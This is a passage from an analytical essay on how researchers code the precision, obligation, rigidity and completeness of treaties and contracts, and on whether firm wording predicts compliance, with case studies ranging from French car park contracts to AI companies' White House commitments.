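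An agreement can therefore have high compliance but little effect, or the reverse. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in another article in Simmons and Steinberg's reader, argue that compliance rates are often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would do anyway. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2012), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, similarly observe that compliance rates often reveal little, because states influence the content of agreements and choose which to join. They add that some of the most effective legal institutions have very low formal compliance.

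Stringency needs its own code, and it is harder to obtain than the other three because the text doesn't contain the baseline. The coder has to find or make an estimate of what the party would have done without the agreement. Ideally the estimate dates from before the agreement took effect, since a coder who knows that a state met its target may conclude that the target was easy.

### The problem with a single score

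Researchers often want one number for legalization to compare with compliance or some other outcome. The simplest method gives each high rating a 1 and each low rating a 0 and adds them up. Other methods weight the dimensions first. The table applies four sets of weights to four instruments, using Abbott and colleagues' ratings. The weights are in the order obligation, delegation, precision.

| Instrument | Equal weights | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 1 |
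|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (binding, precise, little delegation) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Agenda 21 (non-binding, precise, some delegation) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Vienna ozone convention (binding, vague, little delegation) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Helsinki Final Act (non-binding, precise, little delegation) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With equal weights, the Vienna Convention and the Helsinki Final Act both score 1, although the Convention is a treaty that imposes general duties and the Final Act has exact provisions but no legal force. A researcher who found that agreements scoring 1 have little effect could not tell whether governments had exploited vague wording or ignored texts that did not bind them.

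Weighting obligation most heavily separates those two, but weights of 3, 2, 1 give the Vienna Convention the same score as Agenda 21. The last two columns break this tie in opposite directions, even though both follow Abbott and colleagues' order of importance. Weights of 4, 3, 2 happen to reproduce their ranking of all eight types, while weights of 4, 2, 1 swap types IV and V, the pair they said could not be ranked without more detail.

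A weighted sum adds the same amount for precision whether or not there is a court, so no choice of weights solves the whole problem. An exact definition matters less in a competition law that judges will interpret than in an arms treaty that each side interprets for itself. Researchers can allow for this by keeping the three codes separate and testing whether the effect of precision changes with delegation.

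## Measuring completeness and discretion in contracts

An agreement can state every duty firmly and exactly and still fail to cover the situation its parties end up in. Codes for obligation and precision don't capture such gaps, because coders apply them to the provisions that exist. Economists who study contracts have paid more attention to these gaps. They call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in each circumstance that may arise. No real contract is complete, so the useful question is how and how far a contract falls short.

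### Discretion and rigidity

Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, trace incompleteness to the cost of describing things. Their model treats a contract as a set of statements that match circumstances to conduct, and describing either one costs something. Drafters can economise in two ways, which lead to different faults:

- **Discretion:** the contract doesn't describe the conduct in enough detail, so the party chooses what to do.
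- **Rigidity:** the contract describes the conduct but not the circumstances that ought to change it, so the duty stays the same whatever happens.

An invented example shows when each one is worth using. A shopping centre hires a contractor to look after its car park for 100 winter days and expects snow on 10 of them. Sweeping on a dry day brings a net gain of 10, ploughing on a snowy day brings a net gain of 50, and sweeping on a snowy day brings a net loss of 10. A contractor with no instructions does nothing. Each task or condition costs *c* to write into the contract.

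| Contract | Items described | Value before writing costs | Net value, *c* = 100 | Net value, *c* = 400 | Net value, *c* = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If it snows, plough; otherwise, sweep" | 3 | 1,400 | 1,100 | 200 | −1,300 |
| "Sweep every day" | 1 | 800 | 700 | 400 | −100 |
| "If it snows, plough" | 2 | 500 | 300 | −300 | −1,300 |
| No instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The complete contract is best when *c* is below 300. Between 300 and 800, the rigid contract "Sweep every day" is best, and above 800 the parties do best to write nothing and leave the contractor full discretion. If snow fell on 20 days instead of 10, the complete contract would remain best until *c* reached 600. Drafters who weigh costs this way will therefore leave out rare circumstances first.

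One contract can have both faults, rigidity and discretion. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, governments promise to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings. The agreement is rigid because the ceilings mostly don't change with economic conditions, and it leaves discretion because governments may set any tariff below them. It also has an escape clause that allows temporary protection for an industry in trouble. Treaty coders record such a clause as a weaker obligation. In the economists' terms, the clause makes the agreement less rigid, and so more complete, because it specifies what may happen in a particular circumstance.

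The written text may also be only part of the deal. In a later model from *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008), the parties deal repeatedly and can rely on informal promises as well as formal ones. A contractor who hopes to be hired again next winter may plough snow without being told to. Two firms that trust each other can therefore have a contract with little detail and few disputes, and a researcher who sees only the document will underestimate how much they have agreed.

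Gaps in a contract can come from the costs of thinking and reading as well as writing. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008) starts from the effort of thinking of contingencies. *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs* (Rasmusen 2001) argues that the cost of reading matters as much as the cost of writing, since each side has to examine the clauses the other proposes. The snow clause could be missing because it was expensive to draft, because nobody thought of snow, or because the contractor didn't want to read another clause. The text is the same in all three cases, so even a perfect measure of completeness would not show which explanation is right.

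### Counting keywords in public and private contracts

To measure rigidity as Battigalli and Maggi define it, a reader would have to list the circumstances that matter to a deal and check whether the duties change with them. Nobody can do that by hand for thousands of contracts, so researchers with large collections have counted keywords instead, and the meaning of "rigidity" has changed in the process.

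Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz (2016), in *Rigidity of Public Contracts*, call provisions rigid if they impose strict enforcement, tolerate little adaptation and penalise deviation. Their explanation for rigidity is political. Officials who spend public money have to worry that a rival party or a losing bidder will allege favouritism, and fixed procedures give such critics less to attack. They therefore expect contracts open to public scrutiny to contain more rigid provisions than purely private ones.

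They collected 206,677 contracts that companies had attached to their annual reports to the US securities regulator between 1998 and 2013. Software then searched for keywords in seven categories: arbitration, certification, evaluation, litigation, penalties, termination and design. The words for penalties, for example, are "fine", "penalty" and "sanction", along with their variants. The score for each category is

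ln(number of keywords / length)

where length is the geometric average of how often "the", "and" and "of" appear, a shortcut that keeps formatting code out of the count. If a contract has 400, 200 and 100 of these three words, its length is the cube root of 400 × 200 × 100, or 200. With 10 penalty words it scores ln(10/200), about −3.0, and with 20 it scores about −2.3.

For the main comparison, Moszoro and colleagues narrowed the collection to 7,190 commercial contracts and amendments, 889 of them from utilities and similar industries. Utilities' contracts were about 25 percent longer than private ones and had roughly 30 percent more keywords for arbitration, evaluation, litigation and penalties. Politics seemed to matter too, since the public contracts were about 26 percent longer in states where the governor had won by less than 10 points.

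Moszoro and colleagues also counted flexible terms such as "reasonable", "timely", "good faith" and "satisfactory", and found no significant difference between public and private contracts. If strict and flexible wording were opposite ends of one scale, the public contracts should have had clearly fewer of these terms. Drafters seem to add strict procedures without removing the flexible phrases, so the two need separate scores.

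A contract with no penalty words drops out of the penalty comparison instead of receiving a low score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The comparison therefore measures how often penalty words appear in contracts that contain any, not how many contracts have a penalty clause. The "public" contracts come from regulated companies, not governments. The data also lack each contract's value and duration, and large, long-lasting deals probably need more procedure whoever signs them.

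### French car parks

Beuve, Moszoro and Saussier (2019), in *Political Contestability and Public Contract Rigidity*, removed much of that variation by studying one product from one supplier. Their sample has 279 contracts between France's leading car park operator and its customers, 233 of them with 132 public authorities and the rest with 24 private businesses such as clinics, shopping malls and airports. Running a car park for a public hospital is much like running one for a private clinic, so differences in wording are less likely to come from the work itself.

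After scanning the contracts into text, the researchers counted keywords from a longer list covering seven categories. They converted each count to a z-score (the count minus the average for all contracts, divided by the standard deviation) and added the z-scores together. The average public contract had 13.6 penalty words, compared with 6.0 in the average private one. With controls for the type and duration of the contract, the number of parking places and other features, the total score was 10.8 points higher for public contracts than for private ones.

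Beuve and colleagues divide this gap by seven and describe it as 1.5 standard deviations, which is probably an overstatement. A sum of seven ordinary z-scores can't have a standard deviation above 7 across the sample, but the published standard deviations of the total are 19.0 for contracts to operate a car park and 15.4 for simpler service contracts. Measured against those, the gap is about 0.6 or 0.7 of a standard deviation. With all the controls included, it is significant only at the 10 percent level.

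The main score has no correction for length either, so a longer contract will usually score higher. An alternative version divides by the logarithm of the number of words, but this hardly helps. When a contract grows from 5,000 to 10,000 words, the logarithm rises only from 8.5 to 9.2, so if the number of keywords also doubles, the corrected count still rises by 85 percent.

A change in the law provides better evidence on the political explanation. In January 1993, after a series of corruption scandals, France passed the Sapin Act, which made open calls for bids mandatory and exposed local contracts to more scrutiny. Beuve and colleagues found 29 towns with contracts from both before and after the Act, 94 contracts in all. In towns where elections were consistently close, scores rose by 11 to 16 points more than in the other towns. The sample is small, but there is no obvious reason for parking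 itself to have changed more in closely contested towns. Political risk did affect the contracts, even if part of the effect was only to make them longer.

Whether the score measures rigidity depends on the definition. The French keyword list includes "if", "subject to", "provided that" and "whenever", and each of them raises the score. In Battigalli and Maggi's model, however, adding "if it snows" to a contract makes it less rigid. The public contracts had about 11 of these terms on average and the private ones about 5, so the public contracts may well have been more adaptable by that definition.

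Kosnik (2014), in *Determinants of contract completeness*, studied nearly three decades of American licences for hydroelectric dams, using regression and computer analysis of the text. The licences became more flexible as environmental concerns grew. This makes sense if regulators expected to learn more about a river later and wanted room to respond. Kosnik describes a choice between a flexible but incomplete contract and a rigid but comprehensive one. The car park clause, "If it snows, plough; otherwise, sweep", is a third option because it is comprehensive and adapts to the weather. But drafters can write such a clause only if they know what to plan for, and a regulator may not yet know which fish will decline.

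### Clauses that leave the decision open

Silence leaves a party free by omission. Drafters can also grant freedom in words, and some common formulas do so in quite different ways.

A clause that lets a landlord refuse a subtenant "in its sole discretion" leaves the decision to the landlord and sets no test. A promise to use "reasonable efforts" to sell a product sets a loose test, and a court can later find that the seller's efforts fell short. A "material adverse change" clause in a merger agreement concerns an event rather than anyone's conduct. It lets the buyer withdraw if something seriously damages the target company between signing and closing, and a court decides whether the damage was serious enough. "As appropriate", which also appears in the Seoul commitments, is harder to classify because it doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

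As with escape clauses, a coder should record who judges and by what test. It also helps to read the surrounding text. When Pfizer agreed to buy its rival drug company Wyeth, Wyeth promised "reasonable best efforts" to preserve its assets and keep its staff. The contract then listed exact limits, including a ban on buying stakes in other businesses for more than $50 million each or $200 million in total. A coder who only searched for vague words would flag the first promise and miss how much the list narrows it.

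In *Rational Contract Design*, Thomas (2023) likens precise contract terms to Kaplow's rules and vague ones to his standards. A vague term might let an employer dismiss an executive for "gross misconduct", while a precise one might name specific acts, such as a sexual relationship with a colleague.

Kaplow's cost argument is also the usual explanation of why firms choose vague terms. Scott and Triantis applied it to contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), which defends vague terms as a way to shift spending from negotiation to litigation. If a precise definition would cost $50,000 to negotiate, and a vague one carries a 2 percent chance of a $1 million lawsuit, the vague one is cheaper, with an expected cost of $20,000. If the chance of a lawsuit is 10 percent, the vague one has an expected cost of $100,000 and the precise one is cheaper.

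Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, think this explanation can't be complete for mergers. The parties could let the buyer leave if revenue falls by 20 percent, which is easy to draft and check, but the typical clause still uses only the phrase "material adverse change". One drawback of the number is that it can mislead. Revenue may dip because a customer paid late, or hold up for a quarter while the business is collapsing.

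More surprisingly, they argue that the expense of litigation can be useful. Suppose a buyer pulls out of a deal, claiming that the business has been damaged. The seller stands to lose $100 million and would have to spend $20 million to sue. The seller knows whether the damage is real, but the buyer doesn't. If it isn't real, the seller has perhaps an 80 percent chance of winning, so suing is worth 80 − 20 = $60 million. If it is real, the chance is perhaps 10 percent, and suing is worth 10 − 20 = −$10 million. The seller therefore sues only when the damage isn't real. If litigation were free, the seller would sue either way, so the decision to sue wouldn't show whether the damage was real.

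With these numbers, the screen works as long as the case costs between $10 million and $80 million. The parties can influence whether it works by choosing arbitration or limiting the exchange of evidence, which makes a dispute cheaper, or by fixing a fee for walking away, which changes what is at stake. If such a fee capped the seller's award at $20 million, a seller with a good case would expect to win only $16 million and would not spend $20 million to sue. Choi and Triantis claim only that vagueness can work this way, and they do not compare it with other solutions.

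Vague clauses affect bargaining. In 2007 the buyer of the mortgage lender Accredited Home Lenders claimed that a material adverse change had occurred, and the two sides settled on $295 million instead of about $400 million. As of 2010, according to Choi and Triantis, no buyer had proved such a change to the Delaware courts, which hear many of these cases. That changed in 2018, when a Delaware judge released the German company Fresenius from its $4.75 billion agreement to buy the drug maker Akorn. *Collaborative Intent* (Hwang 2022) calls the decision unprecedented. The opinion was 246 pages long, which Adams Drafting's *Some Thoughts on Akorn v. Fresenius* takes as a sign of how expensive and messy fights over vague terms can be.

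There is less evidence that drafters plan any of this. Thomas argues that they couldn't, because they would have to predict at signing which disputes will arise, how likely each one is, when it will happen and what it will cost. The theory also assumes that the two sides minimise their joint costs, but each side pursues its own interests and withholds information from the other. Thomas points out that many drafting manuals simply tell lawyers to be precise, and proposes a short decision tree as a realistic substitute for the calculation.

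This criticism describes practice convincingly, and it limits what a coder can infer. A vague term may be a deliberate screen, a compromise between tired negotiators, a win for the side that gains more from uncertainty, or a phrase copied from the last deal. The coder can record that the term is vague and who will interpret it, but can't treat the vagueness as evidence of strategy.

### Extracting who must do what

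Keyword counts don't capture grammar, so they can't show whether "shall" gives an employer a duty or a worker a right. Parsing software can show this at least some of the time, because it identifies how the words in a sentence relate to one another, including which noun is the subject of which verb.

*The Language of Contract* (Ash, MacLeod and Naidu, 2019, preliminary draft) parses about 30,000 agreements between Canadian employers and unions from 1986 to 2015. It sorts statements into four types by the modal verb, the main verb and whether the sentence contains a negation. The table gives the most common patterns.

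| Type | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "Shall", "will" or "must" with an active verb | "shall provide" |
| Prohibition | A negated modal with an active verb | "shall not use" |
| Permission | "May" or "can" with an active verb | "may request" |
| Entitlement | "Shall", "will" or "must" with a passive verb, or with "have", "receive" or "retain" | "shall be paid" |

An invented passage shows the procedure: "Employees on the night shift work alone. They shall receive two days of rest each week."

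1. The software replaces the pronoun, so the second sentence begins "Employees on the night shift shall receive".
2. The parser identifies "employees" as the subject, "receive" as the main verb, "shall" as its modal and "two days of rest" as the object.
3. A dictionary of synonyms places "employees" in the worker group. The other groups are union, owner and manager.
4. "Shall" counts as strict, and there is no "not".
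5. "Receive" is on the list of entitlement verbs. A strict modal with an entitlement verb and no negation makes the sentence an entitlement.
6. The rest of the sentence goes to a model that groups clauses by topic, such as scheduling, overtime or sick leave.

The output is one entitlement for workers. A search for "shall" would have recorded a duty instead, and might have assigned it to the employees by picking the nearest noun.

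The average agreement contained 428 obligations, 241 entitlements, 23 prohibitions and 4 permissions. Obligations fell about equally on employers and workers, while almost all the entitlements went to workers. Ash and colleagues calculated worker control, which is roughly the share of statements that give workers something or restrict the employer.

The count of four permissions looks too low. The average agreement has 332 modal verbs, and "may" accounts for about an eighth of the modal verbs in the tabulation, which implies around 40 uses of "may" per agreement. Even if half of those go with passive verbs, the published rules should produce far more than four permissions.

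The evidence for the overall measure is better than for most text scores. The 2019 draft compared it with a management survey of 52 manufacturing firms. A later version of the project, *Worker Rights in Collective Bargaining* (Arold, Ash and colleagues, 2025), found that when provinces raised taxes on labour income, agreements devoted a larger share of their clauses to worker rights and pre-tax wages fell. This is the expected result if workers value the clauses, since wages are taxed and rights are not, and a score that captured only grammatical noise would be unlikely to show it. The paper estimates that workers value a one-standard-deviation increase in rights at about 5.7 percent of wages.

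The software can still badly misclassify individual sentences. Its rules treat a strict modal with a passive verb as an entitlement, which works for "shall be paid". But "Employees shall be dismissed for theft" has the same grammar, so the software would record dismissal as a worker's entitlement. Similar wording is common in the data, where "employee shall be laid off" is among the most frequent combinations. Some of those clauses do protect workers, for example by requiring layoffs to follow seniority, but the software can't identify them from grammar alone.

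The parser also does not measure precision. It classifies both "The distributor shall use reasonable efforts to sell the product" and "The distributor shall sell 1,000 units" as obligations. DIMI would detect "reasonable" in the first sentence, and a parser can detect the plainly worded permissions that DIMI misses, so running both on the same text would catch more than either does alone.

The counts also can't be interpreted without knowing which side decides matters the agreement doesn't mention. Ash and colleagues assume that an employer has authority over the workplace by default and that the agreement mainly limits that authority. An employer with few permissions in the text may therefore have a great deal of discretion, because it doesn't need permission for anything the agreement leaves out. In a contract between two independent companies, there may be no side with this default authority.

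Political scientists have used similar parsing on American state laws to estimate how much freedom legislatures give to agencies and governors. "The agency may issue a permit" counts towards discretion, while "The agency shall issue a permit within 30 days" counts as an instruction. Sentences are again difficult to code when the verb suggests one reading and the condition suggests another. "The agency shall issue a permit if it considers the applicant suitable" is worded as a duty but leaves the agency to decide almost everything.

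### What the counts miss

Contract researchers rarely check their measures against one another. *Analyzing Contracts* (Greenberg, Kitaevich and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the field and found that few studies combine close reading with statistics, and that very few of those follow uniform practices to ensure good data. A simple way to compare measures is to change one sentence in a contract and see how each score changes. For example, the shopping centre could replace "The contractor shall sweep every day" with "If it snows, the contractor shall plough. Otherwise, the contractor shall sweep."

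| Approach | Verdict on the new wording |
|---|---|
| Battigalli and Maggi's definition | Less rigid, because the duty now depends on the weather |
| Moszoro and colleagues' keywords | No score for either version, because neither contains a keyword |
| Beuve and colleagues' keywords | More rigid, because "if" is a keyword |
| Ash and colleagues' clause count | More rigid, because there are two clauses instead of one |

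For the study in the last row, Ash and colleagues' statistical model uses the number of clauses to estimate an agreement's rigidity, so "rigidity" there means little more than length. Each measure may be useful for its own purpose, but a finding that one group of contracts is "more rigid" can't be carried over from one study to another.

Length is also a poor guide to completeness. Beuve and colleagues mention a private contract for 60 kilometres of forest road in Latin America that took ten pages, while a comparable public contract usually takes several hundred. The ten pages covered the price per kilometre, the payment schedule, the width and thickness of the asphalt, the standard of service and the penalties for falling short. The public contract might cover more contingencies, or it might add more procedure around the same duties, and a word count can't distinguish between the two.

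Adding words to a contract does not always make it more complete. Definitions of a material adverse effect, a term similar to material adverse change, nearly tripled in average length over two decades as lawyers negotiated exceptions deal by deal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect* (2023) argues that under Delaware law standard clauses would provide the same benefits without the prolonged haggling. If so, a measure based on length would show a large gain in completeness over a period when the parties' rights barely changed.

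Extra detail can even create a gap in a contract. The clothing company J. Crew had a loan agreement that limited how it could move assets out of its lenders' reach. The section on investments alone contained 21 exceptions, according to *Loopholes in Complex Contracts*. J. Crew claimed that one of them allowed it to transfer collateral to a subsidiary that the lenders couldn't touch. Borrowers including Neiman Marcus, PetSmart and Cirque du Soleil followed with similar deals, according to a summary by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024). Each exception was presumably meant to settle some circumstance in advance. A clause count would have rated J. Crew's agreement as unusually complete, even though each exception also gave a clever borrower another place to look for a mistake.

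A count also leaves out what courts supply. Bolton notes in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts* that courts interpret unwritten terms as well as written ones, though they have limited room where the written terms are unambiguous. In the merger cases, Delaware judges have required a material adverse change to be "durationally significant", so one bad quarter will not normally release a buyer who plans to run the company for years. Two contracts with identical text can therefore differ in completeness if different courts interpret them.

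The same problem affects measures of boilerplate, the standard wording that lawyers copy from one contract to the next. Software usually detects it by comparing each clause with those in similar contracts. If 60 of a loan agreement's 100 sentences also appear in most other loan agreements, its boilerplate share is 60 percent. A high share sometimes means that the drafters put little thought into the deal. But a phrase used in hundreds of contracts has also had more chances to end up in court, and after enough judgments, lawyers may be able to predict the effect of a clumsy old phrase better than that of a new clause that no judge has interpreted.

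That defence of boilerplate works only if drafters respond when a court misinterprets a clause. *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, a book on the limits of contract design, finds that many lawyers leave a standard clause unchanged after an erroneous ruling, even though other courts might follow it. Drafting habits do sometimes change. Higbee, Jennejohn and colleagues (2026) analysed the text of merger agreements and found more new provisions after a legal change in Delaware strengthened the custom of fixing the price first and negotiating the other terms later. Still, a clause that has survived for decades may have a settled meaning that suits the parties, a settled meaning that neither of them wants, or no settled meaning because nobody has sued over it. To find out which, a coder has to read the cases as well as the contract.

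## Whether coded precision and obligation predict compliance

Scholars disagree about whether precise wording makes governments more likely to keep their promises. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes (1993) argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and that breaches result mainly from ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, and uncontrollable social or economic changes. If they are right, clearer wording should reduce breaches, because governments would know what they had promised and others could see when they fell short.

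Goldstein and Martin (2000) expected the opposite in trade. When a government promises to cut the tariff on steel from 20 to 5 percent, steelmakers know what they are about to lose and can press it to break the agreement. A promise to "reduce tariffs substantially" doesn't alarm any particular industry.

Both arguments could be right, since exact wording might prevent accidental breaches but also provoke deliberate ones. Comparing compliance rates for vague and exact agreements can be a very misleading way to judge which effect is larger.

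### How vague wording raises compliance rates

A vague promise is hard to break, so compliance can appear to improve when the wording gets weaker. Suppose that AI companies promise to report serious incidents within 15 days, then replace the deadline with a promise to report "promptly", and some of them become slower. If reviewers accept 20 days as prompt, but not 60, a company that takes 20 days keeps the new promise but would have broken the old one.

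| | "Within 15 days" | "Promptly" |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that report after 10 days | 60 | 40 |
| Companies that report after 20 days | 25 | 30 |
| Companies that report after 60 days | 15 | 30 |
| Average delay | 20 days | 28 days |
| Compliance rate | 60% | 70% |

The compliance rate rises by 10 points, to 70 percent, even though the average report arrives eight days later. If every company had kept reporting at the same speed, the new wording would have raised the rate to 85 percent, because the 25 companies that took 20 days would no longer have counted as late. Slower reporting accounts for the difference between 85 and 70 percent.

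The bias reverses if reviewers count doubtful cases as breaches. A strict reviewer might accept only the 40 companies that reported after 10 days, so a summary of compliance with "promptly" would need to give a range from 40 to 70 percent. A better method is to measure the conduct itself and judge it by the same test under both texts. By the 15-day test, the rate falls from 60 to 40 percent.

### Promises that are easy to keep

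Compliance also depends on which promises governments choose to make. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with orchestras, which can rehearse less and still avoid embarrassment by playing easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. In the example, a school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed the district's orchestras, and counts mistakes at 15 of their concerts and 15 in a rival district that has kept its music budget. Mistakes are equally rare in both, although the first district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. The member concludes that rehearsals make no difference, without accounting for the difficulty of the music.

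Governments can avoid breaches by signing easy treaties, so Downs and colleagues want researchers to control for how demanding a treaty is, which they call its "depth of cooperation". To measure it, they suggest estimating what states would have done without the treaty, using their conduct at the time of signing or the trend in earlier years.

They also explain why depth matters for enforcement, using a model of two countries that each start with a tariff of 100 percent. The countries agree to lower their tariffs, and if one cheats, the other punishes it by raising its own again. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs only two periods of punishment to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on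 the model's assumptions, but the general point is persuasive.

Easy promises can also distort comparisons of wording. Negotiators may use firm, exact wording for what governments already planned to do and vague wording for the difficult parts. Firm provisions would then have better compliance records even if the wording had no effect.

### The dispute over an IMF commitment

Political scientists have argued about how much selection matters for Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty. A country that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions with foreigners. After controlling for economic conditions and other measured differences, Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other countries to impose such restrictions.

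*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalyzed the same data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Non-signatories had restrictions in 76 percent of yearly observations, compared with 26 percent for signatories. But much of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the last four years before signing. The IMF had urged members to remove their restrictions before they signed. The commitment may therefore have screened out countries that were unlikely to comply, without doing much to constrain those that signed.

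To test this, von Stein used a statistical model that tries to account for unmeasured reasons for signing, such as a government's belief in liberal economic policy. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the commitment still made new restrictions 13 percentage points less likely. In the second year the estimated effect was almost zero, compared with 23 points in a model without the correction.

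Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government may sign intending to comply, come under pressure to violate the treaty a few years later, and still comply because it has staked its reputation on doing so. They also showed that most of the fall in the estimate came from other changes to the model, especially in how it accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

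For their own estimate, they paired new signatories with non-signatories that had imposed restrictions equally often over the previous four years. The members of each pair also had similar economic conditions and showed similar signs of willingness to liberalise, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions (95 percent confidence interval, 3.9 to 43.1 points).

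That interval is wide, and matching can only adjust for measured differences. Simmons and Hopkins also found good matches for only 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In one matched group they call representative, the share of countries with restrictions had fallen only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent before signing. Their estimate therefore applies mostly to countries that had not liberalised before signing, unlike many signatories in the full data. Signing probably had some effect at first, since even the sceptical estimate is 13 points, but the size and duration of the effect remain uncertain.

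All the signatories accepted the same article, so this dispute is about obligation and cannot show whether different wording would have changed what they did.

### Firm and flexible wording in the Paris Principles

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher needs provisions that are about equally demanding but differ in how firmly they are worded. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) studies a good approximation, the Paris Principles of 1991. They describe how states should set up national human rights institutions, which are independent agencies that investigate abuses and advise on legislation. The UN General Assembly endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 1993.

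The drafting was unusually hasty. Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days, and few of them represented governments. Four of them wrote the text behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. Latin American ombudsmen, who handle individual complaints against the state, had few representatives there, so the text recommended several typical features of their offices only weakly or not at all. According to someone close to the negotiations, the drafters did not know that Spain's ombudsman existed. They had little chance to work out which features governments would find easy to adopt and to reserve the firm wording for those.

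Linos and Pegram listed 22 safeguards that help such an institution do its job and recorded which of them each of 107 countries had adopted when it set up its institution. They divided the safeguards into three groups according to the wording of the Principles:

- **Firm (8 safeguards):** the wording is precise, unconditional and not optional. The power to start an investigation without waiting for a complaint is in this group.
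- **Flexible (9 safeguards):** the wording is vague, optional or conditional. One example is the power to hear individual complaints.
- **Omitted (5 safeguards):** the Principles do not mention the feature, such as protection for the institution's leaders against dismissal without cause.

A second scholar of international law sorted 21 of the 22 safeguards into the same firm and flexible groups. The firm safeguards do not seem to have been easier to adopt. Institutions founded before the Paris meeting already had 63 percent of them on average, compared with 64 percent of the flexible ones. Experts also rated the two groups almost equally hard to implement, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale.

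Among countries that set up institutions after the meeting, the estimated chance of adopting a safeguard was 74 percent if the Principles stated it firmly and 55 percent if they omitted it. Safeguards worded flexibly were no more likely to be adopted than those omitted. The gap between firmly worded and omitted safeguards was 13 points in democracies (73 versus 60 percent) and 39 points in authoritarian states (81 versus 42 percent).

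This comparison of different safeguards within the same countries is fairly convincing because a country's wealth or politics cannot easily explain the result. Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting. The table gives the estimated chance that an institution had a given safeguard.

| | Firm wording: before | Firm wording: after | Flexible wording: before | Flexible wording: after |
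|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 65% | 78% | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | 65% | 76% | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | 65% | 81% | 64% | 44% |

The 20-point fall in the bottom row is the most surprising result. Linos and Pegram suggest that authoritarian governments wanted foreign approval but feared a powerful monitor, so they may have adopted the safeguards that outsiders could easily check and put less effort into the rest. Something similar happened in Chile, a democracy with a recent authoritarian past. When critics objected that its new institute could not receive individual complaints, a minister answered that this power was not indispensable under the Paris Principles. A UN representative said Chile's institute would be the only one in Latin America without it.

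The before-and-after evidence is weaker, because the countries in the two periods are different and only 30 of those in the analysis are authoritarian. But if the explanation is correct, negotiators who accept flexible wording as a second-best option may gain nothing, or may even encourage some governments to do less. Firm wording may have drawbacks too. Linos and Pegram found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China might have created institutions sooner under looser principles, which fits the earlier finding that demanding treaties attract fewer ratifications.

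The study avoids the problem with "promptly" because it measures whether each safeguard exists, and that test is the same regardless of how the Principles word the safeguard. But it cannot separate precision from obligation, because a provision must have both to count as "firm". A vague duty and an exact suggestion would both count as flexible. In practice, the division between firm and flexible mostly follows "shall" and "may".

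A network of these institutions also gave an "A" grade to members that had all the firmly recommended features, so governments had a visible reward for adopting them. Firm wording probably made the grading easier, but it might have had less effect without the grades.

The results favour Chayes and Chayes over Goldstein and Martin, but only for this kind of agreement. A human rights agency doesn't threaten particular industries the way a tariff cut does, so the study doesn't test Goldstein and Martin's argument about trade. The study also measures how governments designed an institution, which is easier to change than how they treat people.

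### AI companies and the White House commitments

The closest evidence on AI companies concerns eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the text into 30 indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the text described, and 0 otherwise. The study counted documents gathered by the end of 2024.

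Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 75.6 percent of the combinations, which Wang and colleagues describe as substantial. But if each gave a 1 about 53 percent of the time, as in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half by chance, which implies a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.51. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments.

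Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, and Apple scored lowest at 13. Scores varied just as much between commitments.

| Commitment | Examples of what a company had to show | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | Marks on AI-made images and audio, and tools to detect them | 92% |
| Public reporting | Reports on each model's capabilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
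| Research on societal risks | Safety research, privacy work and child protection | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchange of non-public information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external attempts to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support for AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer | 35% |
| Third-party reporting | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
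| Security of model weights | Limits on access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no image or audio models automatically received full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent, still the best result. The bottom score has two values because the study gives Palantir zero on weight security in one part and full marks in another.

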